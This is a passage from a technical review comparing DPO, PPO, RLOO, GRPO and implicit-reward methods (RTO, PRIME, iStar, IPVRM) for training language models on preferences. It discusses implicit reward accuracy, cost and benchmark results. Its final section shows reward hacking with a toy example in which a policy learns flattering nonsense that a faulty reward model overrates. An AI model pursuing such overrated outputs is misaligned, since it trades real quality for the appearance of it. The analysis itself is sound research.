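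The advantages are the same as in ordinary PPO with $V+\Phi$ as the critic. For an ideal DPO model, $\Phi(s_t)$ is proportional to the rise in optimal value since the prompt, which is close to what a critic should predict. Suppose PPO trains on the three replies with $\lambda=0$ and a critic that predicts 0 everywhere. Without the token scores, "Dear" and the curt reply both get an advantage of 0, so the policy learns nothing about which to choose. With the scores, "Dear" gets 0.496 and the curt reply still gets 0.

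This account implies that the benefit should depend on the critic and on $\lambda$. Once the critic is accurate, $\Phi$ adds nothing. At $\lambda=1$, $\Phi$ is only a baseline and can at most reduce noise. Zhong and colleagues tested long responses at $\lambda=0.95$, where a poor critic does the most damage. Yuan and colleagues addressed the same weakness by pretraining the critic, and a PPO baseline with a pretrained critic might have closed much of the gap.

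The summarisation experiment also suggests that dense rewards speed up training without changing the optimum. After about 240 iterations, the average implicit reward of the policy's summaries was about 0.4 with RTO and −0.2 with the reward delayed to the last token. The DPO model's own samples must have a positive average implicit reward, because it equals $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy trained with the delayed reward was therefore still below the DPO model on this measure, although its optimum is above it.

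#### The extra reward model

The conventional reward model has only 1 billion parameters, but it may still have a large influence. At the optimum on UltraFeedback, its score has a weight of $\beta_3/\beta_2=100$ in the exponent. The DPO model's log-ratio has a weight of 5, which equals a weight of 50 on its implicit reward because $\beta$ was 0.1. If both models had learned rewards on the same scale, the conventional model would therefore count twice as much as the DPO model. This comparison is only rough, because the PPO code also normalises rewards.

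RS-PPO removes the DPO model from the total reward and scores 1.1 points lower than RTO on Arena-Hard but half a point higher on AlpacaEval. The small reward model and good credit assignment were therefore enough to achieve nearly all of RTO's result. Zhong and colleagues did not test the DPO model's reward alone on UltraFeedback. They also did not run ordinary PPO with the 1-billion-parameter reward model and critic, which would show how much of RS-PPO's lead over PPO comes from shaping and how much from the smaller networks and lower learning rate.

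#### Sampling from the current policy

No variant isolates the effect of on-policy sampling. The closest comparison is between DPO and DDPO, which adds sampling, the small reward model and a higher ratio, but not dense credit. DDPO scored 3.7 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval and 0.1 lower on Arena-Hard. Sampling did little without a good way to assign credit, but it might do more with one.

The reverse test is to keep token credit and drop the sampling. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *TGDPO*, which trains on fixed preference pairs and uses a DPO model's token scores to vary the strength of $\beta$ from token to token. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, compared TGDPO with DPO in four combinations of model and preference labels. TGDPO's win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. A simpler version with fixed token credit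 gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 to 2.1 on Arena-Hard. (Zhao and colleagues' own method updates the credit during training.)

Token credit therefore helps even without PPO, but in most cases the gain is smaller than the difference between DDPO and RTO. This is consistent with the critic explanation, because DPO's loss already applies directly to every token of a response, leaving no delayed reward for token scores to correct.

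## How far can implicit rewards be trusted?

RTO takes its token rewards from a frozen DPO model, so any error in that model's log-ratios directly affects the policy gradient. Such errors are common enough that several groups have looked for their cause, and others now retrain the implicit reward throughout the run.

### Same data, same loss, different accuracy

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones. An explicit reward model adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into a score. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows how often each kind ranked new pairs correctly.

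| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Changes in wording hurt the implicit models most. After training on RewardMATH, they were nearly perfect on held-out problems but only slightly better than chance on the mathematics in another benchmark. Changes in topic did not hurt them in this way, and after training on chat they were 10 points better at judging mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain that advantage.

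The failure is more extreme in a smaller experiment. The prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses were four handwritten ways of agreeing. Both explicit and implicit reward models always ranked these above four ways of disagreeing. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. This is much worse than guessing, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

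### Why the wording matters

Suppose the possible replies are the single words "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", each with probability 0.25, and the training data rank "Yes" above "No". Training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", say by 1 each. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards become 0.76 for "Yes", −1.24 for "No", and −0.24 for both "Sure" and "Nope". The implicit rewards don't rank "Sure" above or below "Nope", because training changed neither word's logit.

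An explicit reward model's score depends on internal representations, which tend to be similar for words with similar meanings, so training that raises the score of "Yes" also raises the score of "Sure". Razin and colleagues prove that explicit and implicit reward models differ in this way for one-token responses, assuming that training leaves the representations fixed. They still found the gap in experiments where they trained the whole network on full-length responses.

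In longer responses, an implicit reward model can generalize in the wrong direction. Phrases that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower that of its paraphrases, and lowering the probability of one way of disagreeing can raise that of others.

Three other explanations failed when tested. The most popular was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is harder. But the implicit reward only measures change from the reference policy. To score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the model need not increase the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta/\beta=5$, a model that initially solves a problem once in a trillion attempts could reach this margin while still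 solving it only about once in seven billion attempts.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but never produced a valid route. The other two possible explanations for the gap were the reference policy's role in the reward and the use of representations from the middle of a response. Removing the reference policy from the implicit model did not close the gap, and neither did training explicit models on the intermediate representations.

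This weakness matters more in PPO than in a one-off ranking task. As training changes the policy, its responses drift away from the wording the reward model was trained on, and PPO makes high-scoring phrasings more likely, including those that score well by mistake. The advantage on new topics helps less if the prompts stay the same.

### When are DPO and RLHF equivalent?

A second line of criticism concerns the theory that makes a DPO model a reward model in the first place. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the optimum of the KL-regularised objective satisfies

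$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes the optimal policy is more likely to give the preferred response than the rejected one. This assumption fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough.

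In the student's email example, the reference policy gives the curt reply with probability 0.5 and the polite one with probability 0.2, so the first term on the right is −0.92. The polite reply's reward is higher by 2, but with $\beta=10$ the second term is only 0.2. The optimal policy therefore still gives the curt reply about twice as often, 46.5% against 22.7%. The curt reply remains more likely for any $\beta$ above about 2.2, though the gap narrows as $\beta$ falls toward that value.

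Yang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two methods have the same objective if and only if the assumption holds for every pair. In the example, 88.1% of labels favour the polite reply, and the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 2. The policy above gives exactly this difference, so DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy even though it makes the curt reply more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that DPO's algebra works whatever the sign. Their proof that the methods diverge relies on a pair whose labels all favour the same response, since the DPO loss then keeps falling as the log-ratio grows. But this also happens when the assumption holds, so the divergence comes from the one-sided labels, not the sign.

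The practical warning is still sound, because a DPO model can reduce its loss and go on favouring the rejected response. Progress also slows as the model shifts toward the preferred response. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy's log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one are −47. By the time the model being trained gives the two responses equal probability, the pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.009.

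Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, but I would not read much into the figure.

The log-probability of a whole response falls with every token, so a preferred response that is longer than its rival usually counts as a violation regardless of its quality. The rewards also seem to be on the wrong scale. They contributed 0.20 on average, which at $\beta=0.1$ means a reward gap of 0.02. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model would split 50.5 to 49.5 on a pair with that gap. A gap of 1.6, the rough estimate for InstructGPT's labellers, would contribute 16.

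Yang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses before preference training. DPO then trailed their own method, which adds a margin to the loss, by 8 to 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, so a bad reference policy clearly hurts DPO. But keeping the reference policy's log-odds from going below zero, which removes the violation directly, gave a win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for the margin method. Most of the margin's benefit therefore seems to come from something other than removing the violation.

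The failure case is fairly harmless for a reward model. In the example with $\beta=10$, the implicit rewards of the curt and polite replies are −0.73 and 1.27, so the gap is still exactly 2. PPO could use these rewards with a smaller penalty to train the policy to be polite. The dependence on wording is more serious, and the main way to address it is to keep retraining the reward on the policy's latest responses.

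### A process reward from outcome labels

Frequent retraining needs cheap labels. A process reward scores each step of a solution, and labelling steps is expensive, whether people do it or a program samples many continuations from each step to see how often they succeed. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid step labels altogether. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$ by fitting its implicit reward for a complete response, $\hat r(y)$, to a label $o$ that is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

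$$L = -\,o\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y)\big) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r(y))\big)$$

Unlike DPO, this loss needs no pairs. The score of an unfinished response is the sum of its token log-ratios so far, and it satisfies

$$q_t = \sum_{i\le t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

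The average runs over the ways the reference policy might finish the response. The formula holds because $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The opening's part of this ratio is the same for every ending, and the rest averages 1. In the student's email, "Dear" had a score of 0.496. The reference policy follows it with the plain ending 60% of the time and the polite one 40%, and the total rewards are −0.027 and 0.973. The formula gives the same score, since $\log(0.6e^{-0.027}+0.4e^{0.973})$ is 0.496.

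$q_t$ is an exponential average of the outcome reward, which lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as an exact expectation. The formula holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own final scores, but not that the final scores are right.

The same fact limits how high the scores can go. Since the probability ratio averages 1 over the reference policy's responses, at most a fraction $e^{-c/\beta}$ of them can have an implicit reward of $c$ or more. With $\beta=0.05$, as in these experiments, no more than one response in about 500 million can reach a reward of 1, which the loss treats as a 73% chance of being correct. A larger fraction of the training responses can reach it only if $\pi_\phi$ has raised the probability of their particular wording. The model can still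 rank new responses well by giving wrong ones rewards far below zero, but its scores are not probabilities of success.

The method worked for ranking solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used the reward to pick the best of up to 64 new solutions. They trained a model with each of four losses, including DPO's, and all four models beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling continuations. Collecting those step labels takes 38.8 times as much compute as training on outcomes, and adding them to the implicit model did not improve it further. Only the worst ranker of the four models got better at solving problems itself, which fits the result on Hamiltonian cycles.

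### PRIME

Process reinforcement through implicit rewards (PRIME), which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, moves this training inside the reinforcement learning loop. The policy and the reward model both start from the same fine-tuned model. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy.
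2. Check each final answer with a program and label it 1 or 0.
3. Update the reward model $\pi_\phi$ on these responses with the loss above.
4. Give every token its log-ratio under the updated reward model.
5. For each token, add up the token rewards from that point on and subtract a leave-one-out baseline. Do the same for the outcome label, and add the two results.
6. Update the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

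Wang and colleagues note that PRIME does not divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids the change of objective that GRPO makes. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Each wrong response then has an outcome advantage of −0.33. Suppose also that one wrong response has a sound first step with a reward of 0.2 and a bad second step with a reward of −0.6. If the baseline for token rewards is zero, the steps get advantages of −0.73 and −0.93, respectively. The policy moves away from both steps, but more strongly from the bad one.

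The token rewards don't cancel when summed over a response, so they affect its total reward as well as how credit is divided among its tokens. If the reward model overrates a response, that response gains reward even when the checker marks its answer wrong. Step 3 limits the damage because the next update trains the reward model on that response with the correct label.

Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used PRIME to raise average performance on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned starting model. The resulting model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks, using 10% as much training data. But the 15.1% gain combines the effect of token rewards with that of reinforcement learning in general. Separating the two requires comparing PRIME with a method that uses only the outcome labels.

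Two later papers made this comparison while testing their own methods. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with RLOO, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Run by | Model and task | Outcome labels only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 31.7 | 29.9 |
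| | Qwen2.5-3B, code | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 38.4 | 39.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B, code | 35.5 | 31.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 33.5 | 34.4 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 9.8 | 9.2 |

PRIME scored higher in four comparisons and lower in four, and most of the differences are about a point. Both groups were promoting rival methods and may have tuned PRIME less carefully than its inventors did. Even so, the token rewards do not reliably improve on outcome labels, and they slow training. Wu and colleagues took 14.6 hours to train the 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PRIME and 9 hours with RLOO.

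### Step rewards for agents

An agent acts many times before it learns whether it has succeeded, so one outcome label says even less about each decision. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea in a method called iStar. A step $a_t$ is everything the agent writes in one turn, its reasoning as well as its action. With $h_t$ for the task and everything the agent has observed so far, the reward for the step is

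$$r(a_t) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)\big]$$

The reference here is the previous version of the policy, so it moves as training proceeds. A positive reward means that the reward model finds the step more likely than did the policy that took it. To train $\pi_\phi$, iStar samples a group of complete attempts at the same task, pairs successful attempts with failed ones and applies the DPO loss to each pair. The agent's advantage is then

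$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{episode}} + \alpha\,A^{\text{step}}(a_t)$$

The first term is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. The second term standardises the step rewards over every step in the group and is weighted by $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and on a visual version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The base models had 7 billion parameters. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

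| Method | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

Adding iStar to RLOO gained 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on Sokoban, much more than PRIME's token rewards gained in mathematics. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from identical states, matched iStar to within run-to-run variation on WebShop but not on Sokoban. Liu and colleagues attribute iStar's results to its coarser rewards, arguing that token-level rewards become too noisy over long attempts. PRIME's lower score is consistent with this explanation, but PRIME also differs from iStar in its loss and reference policy.

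Standardising the step advantages carries a risk when every attempt in a group succeeds. The episode advantages are then all zero, but the step advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, however small the differences between the step rewards. The policy update therefore depends only on the reward model, including its noise. The log-ratios also leave out any luck in how the environment responds, such as which results a search engine returns. WebShop and Sokoban respond fairly predictably, so they hardly test the effect of this omission.

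### Trained on whole responses, scored on prefixes

PRIME and iStar share a weakness that retraining doesn't remove. Their losses depend only on the total score of a finished response or attempt, while the policy update uses the scores of its parts. If a wrong two-step solution should total −2, step scores of 0 and −2 fit the label, but so do −2 and 0, or 1 and −3. Perhaps only one of these pairs assigns the blame correctly. Gao and colleagues argue that training can therefore settle on accidental features, such as formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

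This can happen even though the formula for $q_t$ ties every prefix score to the scores of complete responses, because the formula involves all possible continuations and training uses only a handful.

Their alternative, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), trains on every prefix. It keeps the log-ratio but averages it over the tokens so far,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

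and fits $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ to the final outcome at each position $t$, with a margin that pushes the scores of successful and failed responses further apart. A prefix with an error in it gets the label 1 if the response recovers and ends correctly. This is noise, and it averages out: if six of eight responses that share an opening succeed, the labels for that opening average 0.75, which estimates its chance of success.

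Gao and colleagues tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. The reward models were trained on solutions with tagged steps, and ProcessBench's solutions are formatted differently, so the test also involves a change of wording. Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Base model | Outcome-trained implicit reward | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
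| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

The scores are F1, which balances finding errors against accepting correct solutions. IPVRM improved on the older implicit reward in every case, by 3 to 14 points, and roughly matched the explicit model on three of the four base models. On the easier task of choosing among complete solutions in the familiar format, it gained 3 points on the smallest Qwen model and less than half a point on the others. One would expect this pattern if the older models gave each solution the right total reward but divided it wrongly among the solution's parts.

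The gains were smaller in reinforcement learning. Adding IPVRM's token advantages to GRPO raised average accuracy from 14.5% to 16.3% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3-8B, but by half a point or less for the two Llama models. With the older implicit reward, Qwen3-0.6B reached only 13.3%, below GRPO without token rewards. Gao and colleagues also tried updating every likely next token at each position, including those the policy had not sampled, since the reward model can score them all at once. This added another 0.1 to 1.4 points.

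IPVRM leaves some mismatch between training and use. It trains the average $\bar v_t$, but the policy update uses the change in the running total, $t\,\bar v_t$. If the average stays at 0.5 from one token to the next, the predicted chance of success hasn't changed, so the token should get no credit, but the total still rises by 0.5. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the change in the total is not a difference in probabilities, and they standardise the values before using them, which should remove part of the effect.

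### Checked answers and human preferences

Almost all the evidence for retraining comes from tasks in which a program can check the outcome. On these tasks, fresh labels are very easy to get and nearly always right. The outcome advantage also still trains the policy towards correct answers when the token rewards are poor, which may be why most of PRIME's losses in the comparisons above were by small margins.

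Preferences offer neither safeguard. Each round of retraining would need new judgements from people or from a model standing in for them. Retraining with a model as the judge can keep the implicit reward up to date with the policy's wording, but it builds the judge's mistakes into the reward too. The implicit reward is also weaker to begin with. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, it matched the explicit reward on held-out mathematics but trailed it by more than 10 points on held-out chat.

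The closest thing to a test is iStar's third environment, SOTOPIA, in which two characters with private goals hold a conversation and no program can check who did well. Liu and colleagues counted a conversation as successful if it scored above 6 out of 10 for achieving the goal. They report that iStar improved goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also did the final scoring, so the result shows that the method can work without a program to check outcomes, but not that people would prefer the conversations.

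Until someone retrains an implicit reward on fresh human judgements, RS-PPO offers the safer way to use one in preference training. An explicit reward model determines the total reward, and the implicit reward only moves credit between tokens. Like a critic's errors, the implicit reward's errors then bias the update only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

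## When is a policy gradient worth its cost over direct preference training?

DPO trains on stored preference pairs, while a policy gradient method has to generate new responses throughout training and usually needs a reward model to score them. When both use the same preference data, neither is reliably better, and DPO uses less compute. Training on new responses helps most when the reward model reflects information missing from the stored pairs, but it can make the language model much worse when the reward model is wrong.

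DPO keeps two models in memory, RLOO and GRPO three, and PPO four. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the GPU time needed to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Anthropic's dialogue data with four H100s. DPO took 18.7 GPU-hours, GRPO 30.6 and PPO 58.1. The GRPO and PPO figures each include 12.5 GPU-hours for training the reward model, so GRPO's policy training took no longer than DPO's.

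Those replies had at most 256 tokens, so sampling them took little compute. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) reports that GRPO took more than 12 times as long with fresh samples as with stored responses.

### The comparisons of 2024

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT had been trained with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that the academic PPO runs were badly tuned. They normalised the advantages, used large batches and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to programming contests, with models of up to 34 billion parameters.

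*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller lead for PPO. It trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with both methods on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each, and trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO over 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

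*Back to Basics* added REINFORCE-style methods. The table gives win rates (%), as judged by GPT-4, against the reference summaries for Reddit posts and the preferred replies for Anthropic's dialogues.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
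| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO scored highest in every setting, but its lead over DPO shrank from 11 points on summaries to 5 (Pythia) and 2 (Llama) on dialogue. PPO's dialogue results look like they came from a failed run, because its Llama replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO.

*MA-RLHF* (2024) found the same split between tasks with Gemma-2B, with PPO beating DPO on summaries but losing to it on dialogue. The 2024 studies don't establish that one method is better, because the rankings depend so much on the task and the tuning. All of the studies also changed several things at once, since PPO differs from DPO in its samples, its reward model and its loss.

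### What DPO cannot correct

The main argument for sampling is that it corrects the outputs the model actually produces. Suppose the preference data for the student's email compare only the curt and polite replies. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities. A policy that gives the curt, plain and polite replies with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 has the same loss as one that gives them with probabilities 0.025, 0.900 and 0.075. Training on these data would not correct the second policy, even if the plain reply were terrible.

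PPO would sample the plain reply, score it and apply a KL penalty for making it so common. With $\beta=1$, it would settle at 90% plain replies only if the reward model gave that reply a reward of about 4.1, twice that of the polite reply. A reward model that was not trained on the plain reply could overrate it this way, but the error would have to be large.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some policies that minimise it. Their proof relies on a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. A language model gives every response some probability, and in that case any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also PPO's optimum for the policy's own implicit reward, which fits the preference pairs equally well. The practical difference therefore lies in how the two networks generalise to responses outside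 the data. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

He et al. saw a similar drift in their 7-billion-parameter model. As DPO training moved the model further from the reference policy, it kept getting better at predicting people's choices between stored responses, but the win rate of its own responses peaked and then fell. With GRPO, reward and win rate rose together over the range they tested. At small KL divergences from the reference policy, though, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence.

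### Which ingredient helps?

#### Fresh samples

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the reward model fixed and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used 1,000 prompts from real users. An existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst response to each prompt as a DPO pair. Offline DPO therefore also learned from this reward model, but only about responses written by the starting model. They ran the same comparison on mathematics problems with checked answers. All runs used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for sampling.

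| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH500, after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every update | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Fresh samples made a large difference with the same loss. Refreshing them every ten updates gave most of the gain and lets sampling run in parallel with training. Responses to the user prompts also grew longer during online training, and the reward model favoured longer responses. Both benchmarks correct for length or style, but perhaps not fully.

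Liu and colleagues dispute that the advantage of fresh samples comes from the samples themselves. In their initial tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh samples as with stored responses from other models. They then changed the offline losses to reset the reference policy to the previous version of the policy after every step and to limit each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. With both changes, DPO, GRPO and a third method did about as well on stored responses as with fresh samples. For GRPO, training on stored responses took about a sixth as long.

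Liu and colleagues justify the changes with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but they assume that it applies to text as well as gambles. Most of the gain came from resetting the reference policy, which can be explained more simply. DPO's gradient shrinks as the log-ratios grow, and a reset brings them back near zero, so the policy keeps moving. Some of the advantage of online training may therefore come from moving further from the starting model. The method also needs suitable data, since training on the quarter of responses least likely under the starting model gave significantly worse results.

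#### A separate reward model

A reward model fitted to the same pairs as DPO contains no new information about people's preferences, but it can still help. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) showed this with Pythia-2.8B in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They relabelled Anthropic's dialogue pairs with a "gold" reward model built on Mistral-7B, so the true preferences were known, and used the same model to judge the results.

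Offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3% against the starting model's replies and the dataset's preferred replies after 0.92 hours of training. Three rounds of DPO on new samples, labelled by a reward model fitted to the original pairs, reached 72.7% in 2.67 hours. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that uses no new samples. It fits the same kind of reward model, then runs DPO on the original pairs with the reward model's predicted probabilities mixed into the labels. It reached 68.0% in 1.55 hours, so using the reward model without new samples closed half the gap between the other two methods.

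One reason to use a policy gradient is that the explicit reward model is harder to overfit. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a DPO-style implicit model memorised them completely, while an explicit reward model built on the same network could not. The explicit model was also better at identifying the best and worst of several new responses, which is consistent with its advantage on unfamiliar wording. The setting somewhat favours the explicit model, because the gold preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

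#### The loss

The choice of loss seems to matter least. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO each did better on one of the two chat benchmarks, and they scored within a point of each other on MATH500. This is unsurprising because, for two samples from the starting policy, DPO's gradient has exactly the same direction as the self-play policy gradient for win rate.

He and colleagues also found that, over a range of KL penalties, online DPO and its relatives achieved nearly the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as PPO, RLOO and GRPO. DPO with regular resampling therefore provides much of the benefit that people credit to policy gradients.

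### Equal data in 2026

He and colleagues also ran the most complete recent comparison on equal terms. They started every method from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, trained the reward models on the same preference pairs as DPO, and searched over learning rates and penalties separately for each method. GPT-5.2 judged each method's responses against the starting model's.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues (%) | UltraFeedback, length-controlled (%) |
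|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| IPO | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| Online DPO | 81.7 | 69.3 |
| Online IPO | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| PPO | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| RLOO | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| GRPO | 81.6 | 73.3 |

The average results for offline, online and policy gradient methods were within two points of one another on both datasets. PPO varied most between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points on the dialogues, compared with 0.5 for DPO. On a third dataset, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO won 65.8% of comparisons, RLOO 63.2% and GRPO 62.6%. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) offers some theoretical support, showing that offline and online training both identify the best response quickly if that response is clearly best and the reward model can represent the true preferences.

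These results seem to conflict with the 30-point gain from fresh samples that Lanchantin and colleagues report. The difference probably comes from the source of the reward. Athene-RM-8B was trained on preference data from outside the experiment, so each new response it scored gave the policy more of that information. A reward model fitted to DPO's own pairs can only extend what those pairs already contain. Sampling also does well when a program checks the answers, which is the extreme case of an informative reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models to follow precise instructions such as format rules, and GRPO consistently beat DPO from the same starting model and prompts.

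He and colleagues' own method beat everything in the table, with 87.8% and 77.9%, for 27.9 GPU-hours on the dialogues. It runs DPO on the stored pairs and adds a small policy gradient on fresh samples, with the model's own implicit reward in place of a reward model. The gradient of the extra term is

$$\lambda(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

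where $\lambda$ is the term's weight, $\beta_1$ scales the implicit reward and $\beta_2$ sets the KL penalty. Since $\beta_1$ is larger, this is a KL penalty with its sign reversed. It pays the policy for going further in the direction in which the pairs have already pushed it. That is useful in small doses and dangerous in larger ones: at $\lambda=0.03$ the final win rate was 87.8%, at 0.05 it was 54.9%, and at 0.10 it was 2.2%.

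### Why a better optimiser can do harm

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error. Pushing the score up selects for both, and the responses with the largest errors in their favour gain the most. Suppose the student's email has a fourth possible reply, a string of flattering nonsense. The reference policy produces it 0.1% of the time, at the expense of the curt reply. Its true reward is −3, but the reward model gives it 5. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective then changes with $\beta$ as follows:

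| | Reference policy | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nonsense | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 61.8% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.76 |
| Average true reward | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.13 | −1.18 |
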